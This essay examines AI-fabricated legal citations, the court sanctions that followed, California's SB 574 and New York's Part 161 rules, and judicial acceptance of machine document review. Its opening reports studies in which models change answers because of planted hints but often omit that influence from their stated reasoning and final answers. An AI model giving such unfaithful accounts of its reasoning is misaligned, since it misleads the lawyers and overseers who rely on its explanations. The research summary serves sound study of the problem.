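Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint reported the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen a certain option in an earlier conversation. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young first ran each question without a hint, then with one, and counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to the option it named. This happened 10,276 times. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 7,161 cases:

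faithfulness rate = 7,161 / 10,276 ≈ 69.7 percent

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient this time, and that the developer may have updated the model. A second method of judging gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent on the same data. The rate evidently depends heavily on the test, so a lawyer can't assume it applies to a legal research product that nobody has tested.

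The models' reasoning mentioned social pressure least often. It acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9 percent of the cases where it mattered, and the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 percent. Lawyers' prompts contain a lot of this kind of pressure because lawyers tell the tool which side they are on. Schwartz's first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue for the conclusion he needed. A model might find the law favorable largely because the prompt asked for favorable law, but give only legal reasons in its explanation.

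Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are the part a busy lawyer reads. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Researchers have also found gaps between models' written reasoning and their answers without using such hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an experiment in which changing the order of the options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36 percent, but their explanations never mentioned the order. In other work, models made mistakes in their written steps and still reached the right answer, which suggests that they computed it at least partly in some other way.

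These experiments all used exam questions, and in most of them the researchers had planted the influence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behavior, then edit the prompt and measure what changed. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

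The researchers then trained models to predict how such edits would affect the models' own behavior, and the predictions improved considerably. To test whether a model has "privileged access", or private knowledge of itself, they trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior. The second model predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model did. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, and this one used only two small models, so it remains unclear whether models have privileged access.

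Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words also gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak AI systems predict what the models would do, but misled stronger ones because the specific, confident claims in them were often wrong.

Looking inside the model may not help a lawyer predict its behavior any better. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's activations and asked it to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

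This doesn't rule out useful mechanistic explanations, which depend on interventions inside the model. The researchers did not let the agent intervene, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Still, someone who wants to know why a model gave a bad answer can learn a lot by changing the prompt and rerunning the model, without access to its internals. One complete investigation of this kind cost the researchers about $1 to $2.

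### How common the cases have become

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, usually fake citations, and a few in which someone alleged the use of AI but the court did not confirm it. The list leaves out accusations that no court accepted and fake citations with no connection to AI. In an entry that predates *Mata*, Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

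Charlotin's list had 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. By October 10 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin added about five cases a day between May and October. These running totals don't translate directly into decisions per year, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he learns of them.

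Many of the cases don't involve a lawyer's duties. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for a center at Stanford Law School, found that most of the American cases came from people representing themselves (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in October 2025). Researchers also can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed.

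### What later judges punished

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of a family winery in Oregon and sought $12 million, according to the ABA Journal. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. When the defendants discovered them, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a correction if the defendants pursued sanctions, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke found that the lawyers had taken no steps to verify the citations, and noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse".

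Clarke struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the claims because the evidence suggested that Couvrette had helped produce the false citations. The lawyers had to pay a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees, a total of $110,204.38, under orders from December 2025 and March 2026 (Vaquill, *Oregon AI Sanction*, 2026).

Sanctions orders are a poor way to find out how AI tools fail. Clarke ended a lawsuit and imposed a six-figure bill although nobody had identified the tool that invented the cases, let alone explained how it did so. The lawyers would have been at fault with any product, but the profession might have learned something from knowing which one they used, for example whether it was a general chatbot or a tool sold for legal research.

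The size of the fine had nothing to do with the tool either. Clarke used a formula from Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, an Oregon Court of Appeals decision about another lawyer's brief. The penalty there was $2,000 for two fake citations and one fake quotation, according to Mealey's' *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes* (2025). If c is the price of a citation and q the price of a quotation, the two penalties give

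2c + q = 2,000

15c + 8q = 15,500

and so c = $500 and q = $1,000. A court can apply this tariff by counting.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the same Manhattan court as *Mata*, a lawyer offered a more elaborate excuse. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who represented the defendant Affable, filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, spotted the problem within two days, sent Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

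Feldman's written response to the judge attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case on a law firm's website. In August, while waiting for a hearing on sanctions, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had cited the real case correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

Feldman testified at the hearing that he had found cases through Google and an AI-assisted research service, then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He thought these reviews had introduced the false citations, which he had mistaken for corrections. Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, did not believe him and concluded that AI had simply invented the citations. She added that even if his account were true, he would have violated Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read. The appeals court above her had held in 2024 that the rule requires, at a minimum,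 that lawyers read the authorities they cite.

Feldman's explanation failed because he tried to show which step in a chain of software had produced the error, whereas the rule concerned a step that he himself had skipped. A mechanistic explanation would have failed for the same reason.

In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a decision on the merits of its defense. Before imposing such a severe sanction, she considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, harmed others, shown a pattern of such conduct or corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. All of these factors weighed against him. In October she also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

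Lawyers who admit the error quickly can fare much better. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another Oregon case that NWSidebar describes, a firm had included two invented citations in a brief. It promptly acknowledged them and voluntarily took remedial steps, which satisfied the judge. The outcome differed from that in *Couvrette* mainly because of how many errors there were and what the lawyers did when they learned of them. The cause of the errors had little to do with it, since a model can invent two cases or fifteen through the same process.

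### Lawyers who sign other people's work

LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research. Such trust is normal in law firms, but Castel found that it could not replace an inquiry. LoDuca knew that Schwartz did not practice in federal court and that the firm's research tools were limited. There was no evidence that LoDuca asked Schwartz how he had done the research, or asked him any questions before signing the April affidavit.

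Castel assessed each lawyer's knowledge and conduct separately, so he did not hold LoDuca responsible for what only Schwartz knew. Under Rule 11, however, a firm shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Castel found nothing exceptional here.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a lawyer in a similar position. Three lawyers had put their names to a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge found that all three had violated rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer in the area who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

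The judge still found that he had committed a violation despite the late delivery, but his candor probably saved him money. LoDuca, by contrast, swore to an affidavit whose contents he knew nothing about and told the court a lie that hid Schwartz's role.

A co-signer can check a filing by asking whether anyone has read the cases and by opening a few of them. Castel observed that reading only the opening passages of the *Varghese* excerpt would have exposed it as nonsensical. A co-signer who has time for neither check can decline to sign. Information about the model's internals would not help much, because the co-signer may not know that a colleague used a model.

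### Whether an explanation of the error could still matter

An explanation is most likely to make a difference when a court considers the lawyer's state of mind. Where a court must find bad faith to impose sanctions, an honest mistake is a defense. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable, and he did not dismiss Schwartz's ignorance of ChatGPT as irrelevant in principle. That ignorance did not excuse Schwartz because he had warnings from Avianca's brief, the court's orders and his own failed search.

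Since then, it has become harder for lawyers to claim ignorance. Failla found that when Feldman wrote his first brief, he already knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would generate faulty citations. In both cases the judges asked what the lawyer knew about the tool's behavior, and a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases has enough warning.

Suppose, though, that a vendor had told a lawyer that its product copies every citation from a database and so cannot invent one. If this explanation was false but the lawyer had good reason to believe it, it could help show that the lawyer acted honestly. It would not excuse a failure to read the cases, and the lawyer could no longer rely on it once an opponent reported that a case was missing. Knowing more about how a model works can also weaken a lawyer's defense, because a lawyer who had studied how a model comes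 to treat an invented name as familiar could hardly claim surprise when it did so.

An expert's later explanation could help a judge decide whether a lawyer's story is true, though it can't change what the lawyer knew beforehand. Feldman claimed that automated checking had corrupted good citations. An expert could have tested this by running the earlier draft through the same programs, perhaps 30 times, and counting how often a real citation came back false. This is close to the method that Karvonen and colleagues used, and it tests the programs without examining how they work internally. The result would be less reliable if a vendor had updated its model in the meantime. A copy of the draft saved before the checks would be better evidence, since it would show whether the false citations were already there.

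An explanation of what caused the error could matter a little more to the size of the penalty. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others like them from repeating the conduct. In *Mata*, Castel took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean records, the publicity they had already suffered and the firm's new training program. A firm could make a similar argument by showing that it had found and fixed the cause of an error, such as staff using a research product with its database search switched off. But a judge would probably be more impressed by a rule that someone reads every cited case before filing, because that rule works whatever the cause of the next error.

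Some courts set the amount of a sanction in ways that even a perfect expert explanation of the model would not change. Oregon's tariff depends on the number of fabrications. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals instead made the lawyers pay $8,044.25, the amount the other side had spent dealing with the fabricated authority. The court's *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* also warns that the presence of fabricated authority in a filing is itself grounds for sanctions, and its definition includes real cases cited for propositions to which they have no reasonable relation.

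Judges sometimes require an explanation for fabricated citations. In *Witkins v McGreevy* (2026), the Oregon Supreme Court ordered the people who filed a petition to confirm every citation under penalty of perjury and explain how the false ones got in. Such an order requires an account of what people did, such as who used the tool and who checked its output. The filers responded the next day and admitted that several authorities were fabricated. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, reports that the response arrived less than 12 hours after the order and cited at least four more cases that do not exist. The court dismissed the petition.

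## Disclosure and certification in California and New York

Judges sanction lawyers after a false citation has reached the court. California and New York have adopted statewide rules meant to stop such citations earlier, but only California's will require lawyers to tell the court that they used AI. That requirement is in Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's Part 161, a rule of the state court system in force since June 1, 2026, relies instead on the lawyer's signature.

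### What California enacted

SB 574 adds a section on generative AI to the law governing California lawyers. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026), lawyers may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Those who use it for assistance must keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people can access, and must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors in anything they use. They must also disclose the use of generative AI to the court "for all documents submitted" to it.

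The bill also adds a paragraph on citations to section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11. A court paper may not contain any citation "that an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The requirement covers citations from every source, so it also binds lawyers who never use AI. It has no exception for a lawyer who believed, after a reasonable inquiry, that the citations were right.

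A judge who finds a violation can sanction the lawyer, and the firm normally shares responsibility. The lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, even when the judge raises the problem. Under Rule 11, lawyers get this period only when the other side asks for sanctions.

The citation paragraph seems not to cover an unverified citation in a discovery motion, such as a motion to compel documents, because Section 128.7 does not apply to those motions. The paragraph also mentions only attorneys, although people representing themselves file many of the fabricated citations.

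### Where accounts of the California law differ

Earlier versions of the bill required that "the attorney" responsible for a filing had "personally read and verified" every citation. That phrase came from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision in which a California appeals court imposed $10,000 in sanctions, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). The last amendment deleted "read and" and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney". Some accounts still include the deleted words because the strike-outs were lost in copying. For example, *SB 574 Advances*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, keeps "read and" in the amended sentence and also prints "the an attorney", a sign of the missing strike-outs.

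After the amendment, any attorney responsible for the filing can verify the citations, perhaps without reading each case in full. Courts have not yet decided what "personally verified" means. The law firm Holland & Knight suggested that the separate duty to verify AI output may require a lawyer to confirm that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point (quoted in Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). If courts apply the same standard to the citation paragraph, lawyers will have to read at least the relevant part of each case.

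Accounts also differ on whether lawyers must tell the court about their use of AI. The enacted text requires them to, but this duty was added late. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) correctly reported that lawyers "wouldn't necessarily have to disclose" their use of AI. The version before an Assembly committee on July 1 still required lawyers only to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public, in wording close to an existing standard for California judges. The enacted bill's official digest omits the duty to tell the court, which may be why Carolino's summary does too.

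The scope of that duty is still unclear. Arnold & Porter point out that the law doesn't specify what form the disclosure must take or how much AI involvement triggers it. For example, a lawyer might use a chatbot to find one case, then read the case and write the brief without AI. *Use AI?* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) describes the duty as applying to lawyers who use AI "to produce court-submitted documents", which might not include this lawyer. The wording of the law itself is broader and probably does include them.

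### New York relies on the signature

An advisory committee of the New York courts rejected a disclosure requirement in favor of a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). Part 161 follows this advice. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), courts should neither prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers nor require them to disclose it. The stated reason is that a filer's duties are the same with or without AI.

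This policy applies throughout the state court system, but the detailed duties are in an appended model rule that binds filers only where a court adopts it. The New York Unified Court System's announcement, *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System* (2026), quotes one of those duties as though it applied everywhere.

Where a court has adopted the model rule, anyone who uses AI on a paper should understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. They must review the paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify both that they reviewed it this way and that it contains no fabrications. Unlike California's citation paragraph, the model rule covers people representing themselves but not papers written without AI. It is also limited to "fabricated or fictitious" content, so a lawyer who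 misrepresents a real case would answer under older rules on candor and frivolous arguments.

A New York judge can still ask about AI later, for example after noticing a citation that looks invented, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. A record of the lawyer's checks would then help. Lawyers should document their verification under a guide the courts issued in October, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

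### What lawyers must tell the court

A court could ask a lawyer to state that AI was used, that a person checked the result, or how the tool reached it. California requires a statement about the use of AI. It also requires lawyers to verify citations, but not to state that they did so, because presenting a paper does not certify this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), the bill's author had agreed to make filers certify that they, or an attorney they supervised, had personally read every cited case, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. New York's model rule does nearly the opposite, requiring lawyers to certify the checking but not to mention the AI.

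Individual judges often require both disclosure and certification. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes the rules of two state trial judges. Justice Peter Weinmann required parties to name the AI program, identify the parts of the filing that contained AI-generated material, and certify that the material was accurate. Justice Grace Hanlon required them to disclose AI use in drafting and attest that they had verified all citations. Part 161 discourages such rules but does not expressly repeal them. It does not apply to federal judges such as Vernon Broderick in Manhattan, whose standing order comes with a sample certification. Broderick can strike papers that lack the certification, according to a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

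| Rule | Must the lawyer state that AI was used? | Must the lawyer state that a person checked? | Must the lawyer explain how the tool reached its result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 574 | Yes | No, but an attorney must verify every citation | No |
| New York, Part 161 policy | No | Only through the general certification in a signature | No |
| New York model rule, where adopted | No | Yes, by signing | No |
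| Justice Weinmann | Yes, naming the program and the passages | Yes | No |
| Justice Hanlon | Yes | Yes, for citations | No |

Courts do not usually require lawyers to explain how an AI tool reached its result, though some judge may have asked for this. Dozens of courts have adopted standing orders on AI, and Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* describes them as requiring disclosure and citation verification. Weinmann's rule comes closest to requiring an explanation, since a judge who knows the program and the passages could find out how that product tends to fail, but the lawyer would still not have to explain anything about the model. This is unsurprising, because a judge can look up a case but has no practical way to check an account of a model's internals.

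The American Arbitration Association, which opposed SB 574 unless amended, told lawmakers that its own AI standards cover "Explainability & Transparency". SB 574 does not require arbitrators to explain AI output either. It forbids them to delegate any part of their decisions to generative AI and requires them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

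### Telling the client

SB 574 does not require lawyers to tell clients about AI. Whether they must do so falls under the duty of communication, which the California State Bar's proposed comments address. The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline on communication, disclosure and consent.

Clients and judges want to know about a lawyer's use of AI for different reasons. A client may care how it affects the fee or who can see confidential documents, and may ask the lawyer not to use it. A judge mainly wants to know whether the filing is reliable. A disclosure at the end of a brief is a poor way to inform a client, who may never read the brief. Lawyers can also safely tell clients more than they can tell courts, because describing the prompts in a filing would show the other side which arguments the lawyer had considered and dropped.

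### Whether courts should ask about AI

Senator Thomas Umberg, who wrote the bill, told an Assembly committee that the aim was to "become transparent as to how AI is implemented in the courts", according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*. But lawmakers dropped a proposal that judges disclose their own reliance on AI, and instead told the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard for judges.

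The main practical benefit of disclosure is that judges and opponents know which briefs to check first. Suppose that 30 of 100 briefs rely heavily on AI, and that 10 percent of these contain a fabricated citation, compared with 1 percent of the other 70. A clerk who has time to check only 20 briefs and picks them at random should expect to catch 20 × (3 + 0.7)/100 = 0.74 bad briefs. If the 30 heavy users disclose and the clerk picks all 20 from their briefs, the expected number rises to 2.

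This advantage disappears if everyone discloses. Word processors and legal databases now include generative AI, which SB 574 defines as any AI system that can generate content resembling its training data. Suppose 65 of the other 70 lawyers also disclose, perhaps because a word processor rephrased a sentence. The clerk, choosing among 95 disclosed briefs, should now expect to catch 20 × (3 + 0.65)/95 ≈ 0.77, hardly better than picking at random. Arnold & Porter advise firms to adopt a standard disclosure statement and adapt it for each filing. If firms don't adapt it, judges will learn almost nothing from it.

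A narrower duty would preserve more of the benefit, but someone has to define its scope. Federal officials were close to shelving their own AI rules partly because of disagreement over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. An unclear duty also invites side disputes. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 574* (2026) warned that an early version of the bill, which did not yet include the duty to tell the court, could lead to extra motions against lawyers and sanctions proceedings.

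New York's other argument against disclosure is that lawyers must verify their papers anyway. *A Tool to Locate but Not Analyze* (2025) reports that advisers to the state's Commercial Division, which hears business cases, called disclosure and certification requirements "unnecessary" obstacles to efficiency. This seems right for citations, since a clerk can look up a suspicious case whether or not AI wrote the filing. The argument is weaker for an AI-written summary of 40 depositions, which a judge cannot check in a few minutes. A disclosure identifying the passages that AI wrote, like the one Weinmann required, would give the other side a reason to compare the summary with the transcripts.

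### Whether SB 574 repeats old duties or forbids useful work

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart concede that the criticism has some merit but reply that court orders and ethics opinions vary from place to place, while a statute is uniform and easier to enforce. Stacy's criticism applies to the duties to protect confidential information and verify output, which California lawyers already had, but not to the statewide duty to tell the court about AI. It applies partly to the citation paragraph, which turns the *Noland* court's statement into a statutory requirement.

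Fraser, in *California SB 574*, written before the bill passed, made the opposite complaint, that the ban on delegation goes too far. Fraser pointed out that the bill defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". In a 1922 case, a California court approved a definition of legal practice that included giving legal advice and preparing contracts. Paralegals and software do much of this work under a lawyer's supervision, but the bill has no exception for supervised delegation. Fraser argued that the bill, read literally, could stop lawyers from using AI to research which form to file. Fraser also questioned whether the legislature can regulate lawyers' use of AI, since the courts admit and regulate lawyers in California.

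The literal reading fits poorly with the rest of the section. Lawmakers also regulated attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law" and required them to verify the citations it produces, which would make little sense if AI were not allowed to do legal research. They barred arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making, but left those words out of the ban for attorneys. When the bill was signed, the governor's office described it in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs".

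A lawyer who has AI draft a brief is probably safe if they then read the authorities and revise the argument, but probably not if they file the draft unread. A court will have to decide whether it is delegation when a lawyer reads the draft closely, likes it and changes nothing.

### A brief with a vendor's report

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI research product to write a brief with 12 citations. The vendor's software monitors the model's activations and labels a citation "grounded" when the activations resemble those recorded for real cases. All 12 citations get this label. The lawyer attaches the vendor's report, signs the brief and files it without opening any of the cases. All 12 cases turn out to exist and support the argument.

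In California, the lawyer has probably violated the citation paragraph anyway. The lawyer's best argument is that the legislature deleted "read and", so an attorney can verify a citation without reading the case, for example by studying a reliable report. The deletion might well protect someone who looked up each case in a database and read only the relevant page. It protects this lawyer much less, because the law still includes the word "personally" and this lawyer only accepted the software's answer. A more detailed report that traced the circuit behind each citation would not help, because the paragraph concerns what an attorney did.

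The lawyer might do better under the duty to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output, especially if the vendor had tested the labels and published their error rate. But a judge would probably find it unreasonable to rely on labels alone when looking up 12 cases is so easy. Attaching the report probably satisfies the duty to disclose AI use, since the law prescribes no form, but it also alerts the judge that software did the checking. The lawyer may also have delegated the practice of law, because deciding whether a case supports an argument is a legal judgment. If the judge orders the lawyer to explain, reading the cases and refiling the brief within 21 days would presumably avoid a sanction under section 128.7.

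In New York, the result depends on whether the judge has adopted the model rule. If so, the lawyer's signature certifies a careful, independent review that never happened. The report does not count as one because it comes from the product that wrote the citations. The lawyer also certifies that the brief contains no fabrications, which is true only by luck. If the judge has not adopted the rule, the lawyer has certified only that the brief contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous argument. That is also true, so any violation would have to rest on another duty, such as competence.

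Suppose one of the 12 cases is real but holds the opposite of what the brief claims. The "grounded" label could still be accurate in the vendor's sense, because the model did recognize a real case. California's duty to verify probably covers this error, at least on Holland & Knight's reading. New York's model rule may not, because nothing in the brief is fabricated. In that case, the judge would have to rely on the older rules about candor and frivolous arguments.

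## Machine review of documents, accepted on sampled results

From January 2027, a California lawyer who relies on software alone to verify 12 citations will probably breach a statutory duty, even if all 12 are right. The same lawyer can already use software to select which of 200,000 documents the other side receives, and may never read most of them. American courts have accepted this use of software since 2012 in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side requests documents from the other. In the leading decisions, judges wanted samples, error rates and some openness about the process, but they did not require anyone to explain why the software had scored a particular document as it did.

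### How software learns to sort documents

A company in a large lawsuit may have millions of emails. Its lawyers must find the responsive ones, meaning those that fall within the other side's requests, and withhold any that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. Reading them all costs too much, so many lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2012) described the usual method of machine review. Senior lawyers read and label a "seed set" of documents. The software identifies properties of those documents and uses them to predict the labels of others. The lawyers label more samples and the software adjusts until its predictions mostly match their labels, which typically takes a few thousand documents. Some products then give every remaining document a score from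 0 to 100. The lawyers might read everything that scores above 15 and, after checking a sample, set the rest aside unread.

### Counting what the software missed

Lawyers measure such a review in three ways. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Elusion is the share of the rejected documents that are relevant.

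Suppose a tool selects 10,000 documents from a collection of 100,000. Lawyers read all 10,000 and find that 8,000 are relevant. Nobody has read the other 90,000, so the lawyers draw a random sample of 1,500 from them and find 15 relevant documents. Then

precision = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80 percent

elusion ≈ 15 / 1,500 = 1 percent

documents missed ≈ 0.01 × 90,000 = 900

recall ≈ 8,000 / (8,000 + 900) ≈ 90 percent

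The figure of 900 is an estimate. Finding 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.56 to 1.64 percent for the true elusion rate. The tool may therefore have missed between about 500 and 1,480 documents, which puts recall between roughly 84 and 94 percent.

A low elusion rate can hide poor recall. If relevant documents are rarer, the tool might select only 1,250 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. An elusion rate of 1 percent among the other 98,750 means that it missed about 990 relevant documents and found only about half of the total. If a lawyer reports a low elusion rate without recall, the rate may mainly reflect how few documents are relevant.

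Sampling suits huge collections because the size of the collection hardly affects the size of the sample needed. In *Da Silva Moore*, the parties needed a sample of 2,399 documents from a collection of about three million to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95 percent confidence. For a collection of 30 million, they would have needed about two more documents.

### What judges asked for

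In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL of sex discrimination. Both sides had agreed that MSL could use predictive coding but disagreed about how. Peck's opinion appears to be the first in which a court approved the technology. He quoted an article he had written the year before, where he said he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether the software achieved reasonably high recall and precision.

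MSL's lawyers labeled a random sample of 2,399 documents and added others they had picked by judgment or found by keyword. They proposed seven more rounds of training with at least 500 documents each, followed by a random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software rejected. They also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document they looked at in this process, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged. The plaintiffs could then see whether MSL was training the software badly. Peck thought lawyers should have to disclose how they labeled a document but not explain why.

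Peck did reject MSL's proposal to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. MSL had proposed that cutoff before anyone knew how many relevant documents scored below it. Peck called this "a pig in a poke" and required the cutoff to depend on the results as well as the cost.

The plaintiffs objected that MSL's lawyers could not certify that a production made this way was complete. Peck replied that no lawyer with more than three million emails could honestly certify that, whatever the search method, and that the rules do not require it. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. A response can meet that standard even if it omits some relevant documents.

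He also had evidence that the traditional methods were worse than lawyers believed. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a rail accident using keywords and other techniques. They thought they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 20 percent. In later research, human reviewers agreed with one another about 70 to 75 percent of the time. A lawyer's confidence in a search is evidently a poor guide to its recall, with or without AI. The district judge upheld Peck's rulings in April 2012, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

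Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents. Judges were still split on whether that party had to reveal its training documents. Peck generally favored cooperation but noted that opponents could check the work without seeing those documents, by looking at an estimate of recall, gaps in what they had received, and samples of the rejected documents. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because lawyers would then avoid it for fear of extra litigation.

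The papers in *Rio Tinto* contain something close to an account of the algorithm. Peck had told the lawyers that their protocol was vague, so they attached a letter summarizing their vendors' methods. One vendor used LibLinear, a software library for linear classifiers. Such a classifier scores a document by adding up weighted features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x might record how often a word appears, and each w is a weight the software learned from the lawyers' labels. Anyone with the list of weights can see which words raised a document's score and by how much. This explanation is far more complete than any researchers can give for a large language model, and it would have been easy to provide. The letter does not include the weights, and Peck approved the protocol without them. The difficulty of finding out how these tools work therefore can't be the only reason for judges'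 lack of interest in it.

The most detailed test is in Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Once a party believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 marked responsive in the review, 500 that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knew the case then labeled all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labeled it before, because knowing that the software had rejected a document might incline the lawyer to agree.

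The results go into a formula for recall. Suppose that, in the earlier example, people had read and rejected 5,000 documents and left 85,000 unread. The lawyer finds 400 responsive documents among the 500 selected, 10 among the 500 that people rejected, and 20 among the 2,000 that the software excluded. Scaled up, these represent 8,000 documents found, 100 that people wrongly rejected, and 850 that the software missed:

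recall ≈ 8,000 / (8,000 + 100 + 850) ≈ 89 percent

Parties that used no software had to pass the same kind of test, with a sample of 2,500 documents that their reviewers had rejected.

Under Gilbert's order, recall of 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider what the review missed. Missing a hundred extra copies of a routine price list would matter much less than missing one email in which two executives agree on a price. The order also requires a party to name its software and describe its process in general terms, including how it will train the algorithm. A lawyer can write that description without knowing what happens inside the classifier.

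### Generative AI as the reviewer

The newest review tools run on large language models, and lawyers direct them with prompts instead of training them on labeled documents. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) compares a detailed prompt to the written instructions a firm gives its human reviewers.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on one of these tools in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in California. In May 2026 LinkedIn disclosed that it was using Relativity aiR without a training set. The tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and people would check samples from each category of result. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), a former judge who had joined a law firm, called Beeler's order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. But Beeler did not have to decide whether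 the tool was acceptable, because the plaintiffs never challenged it.

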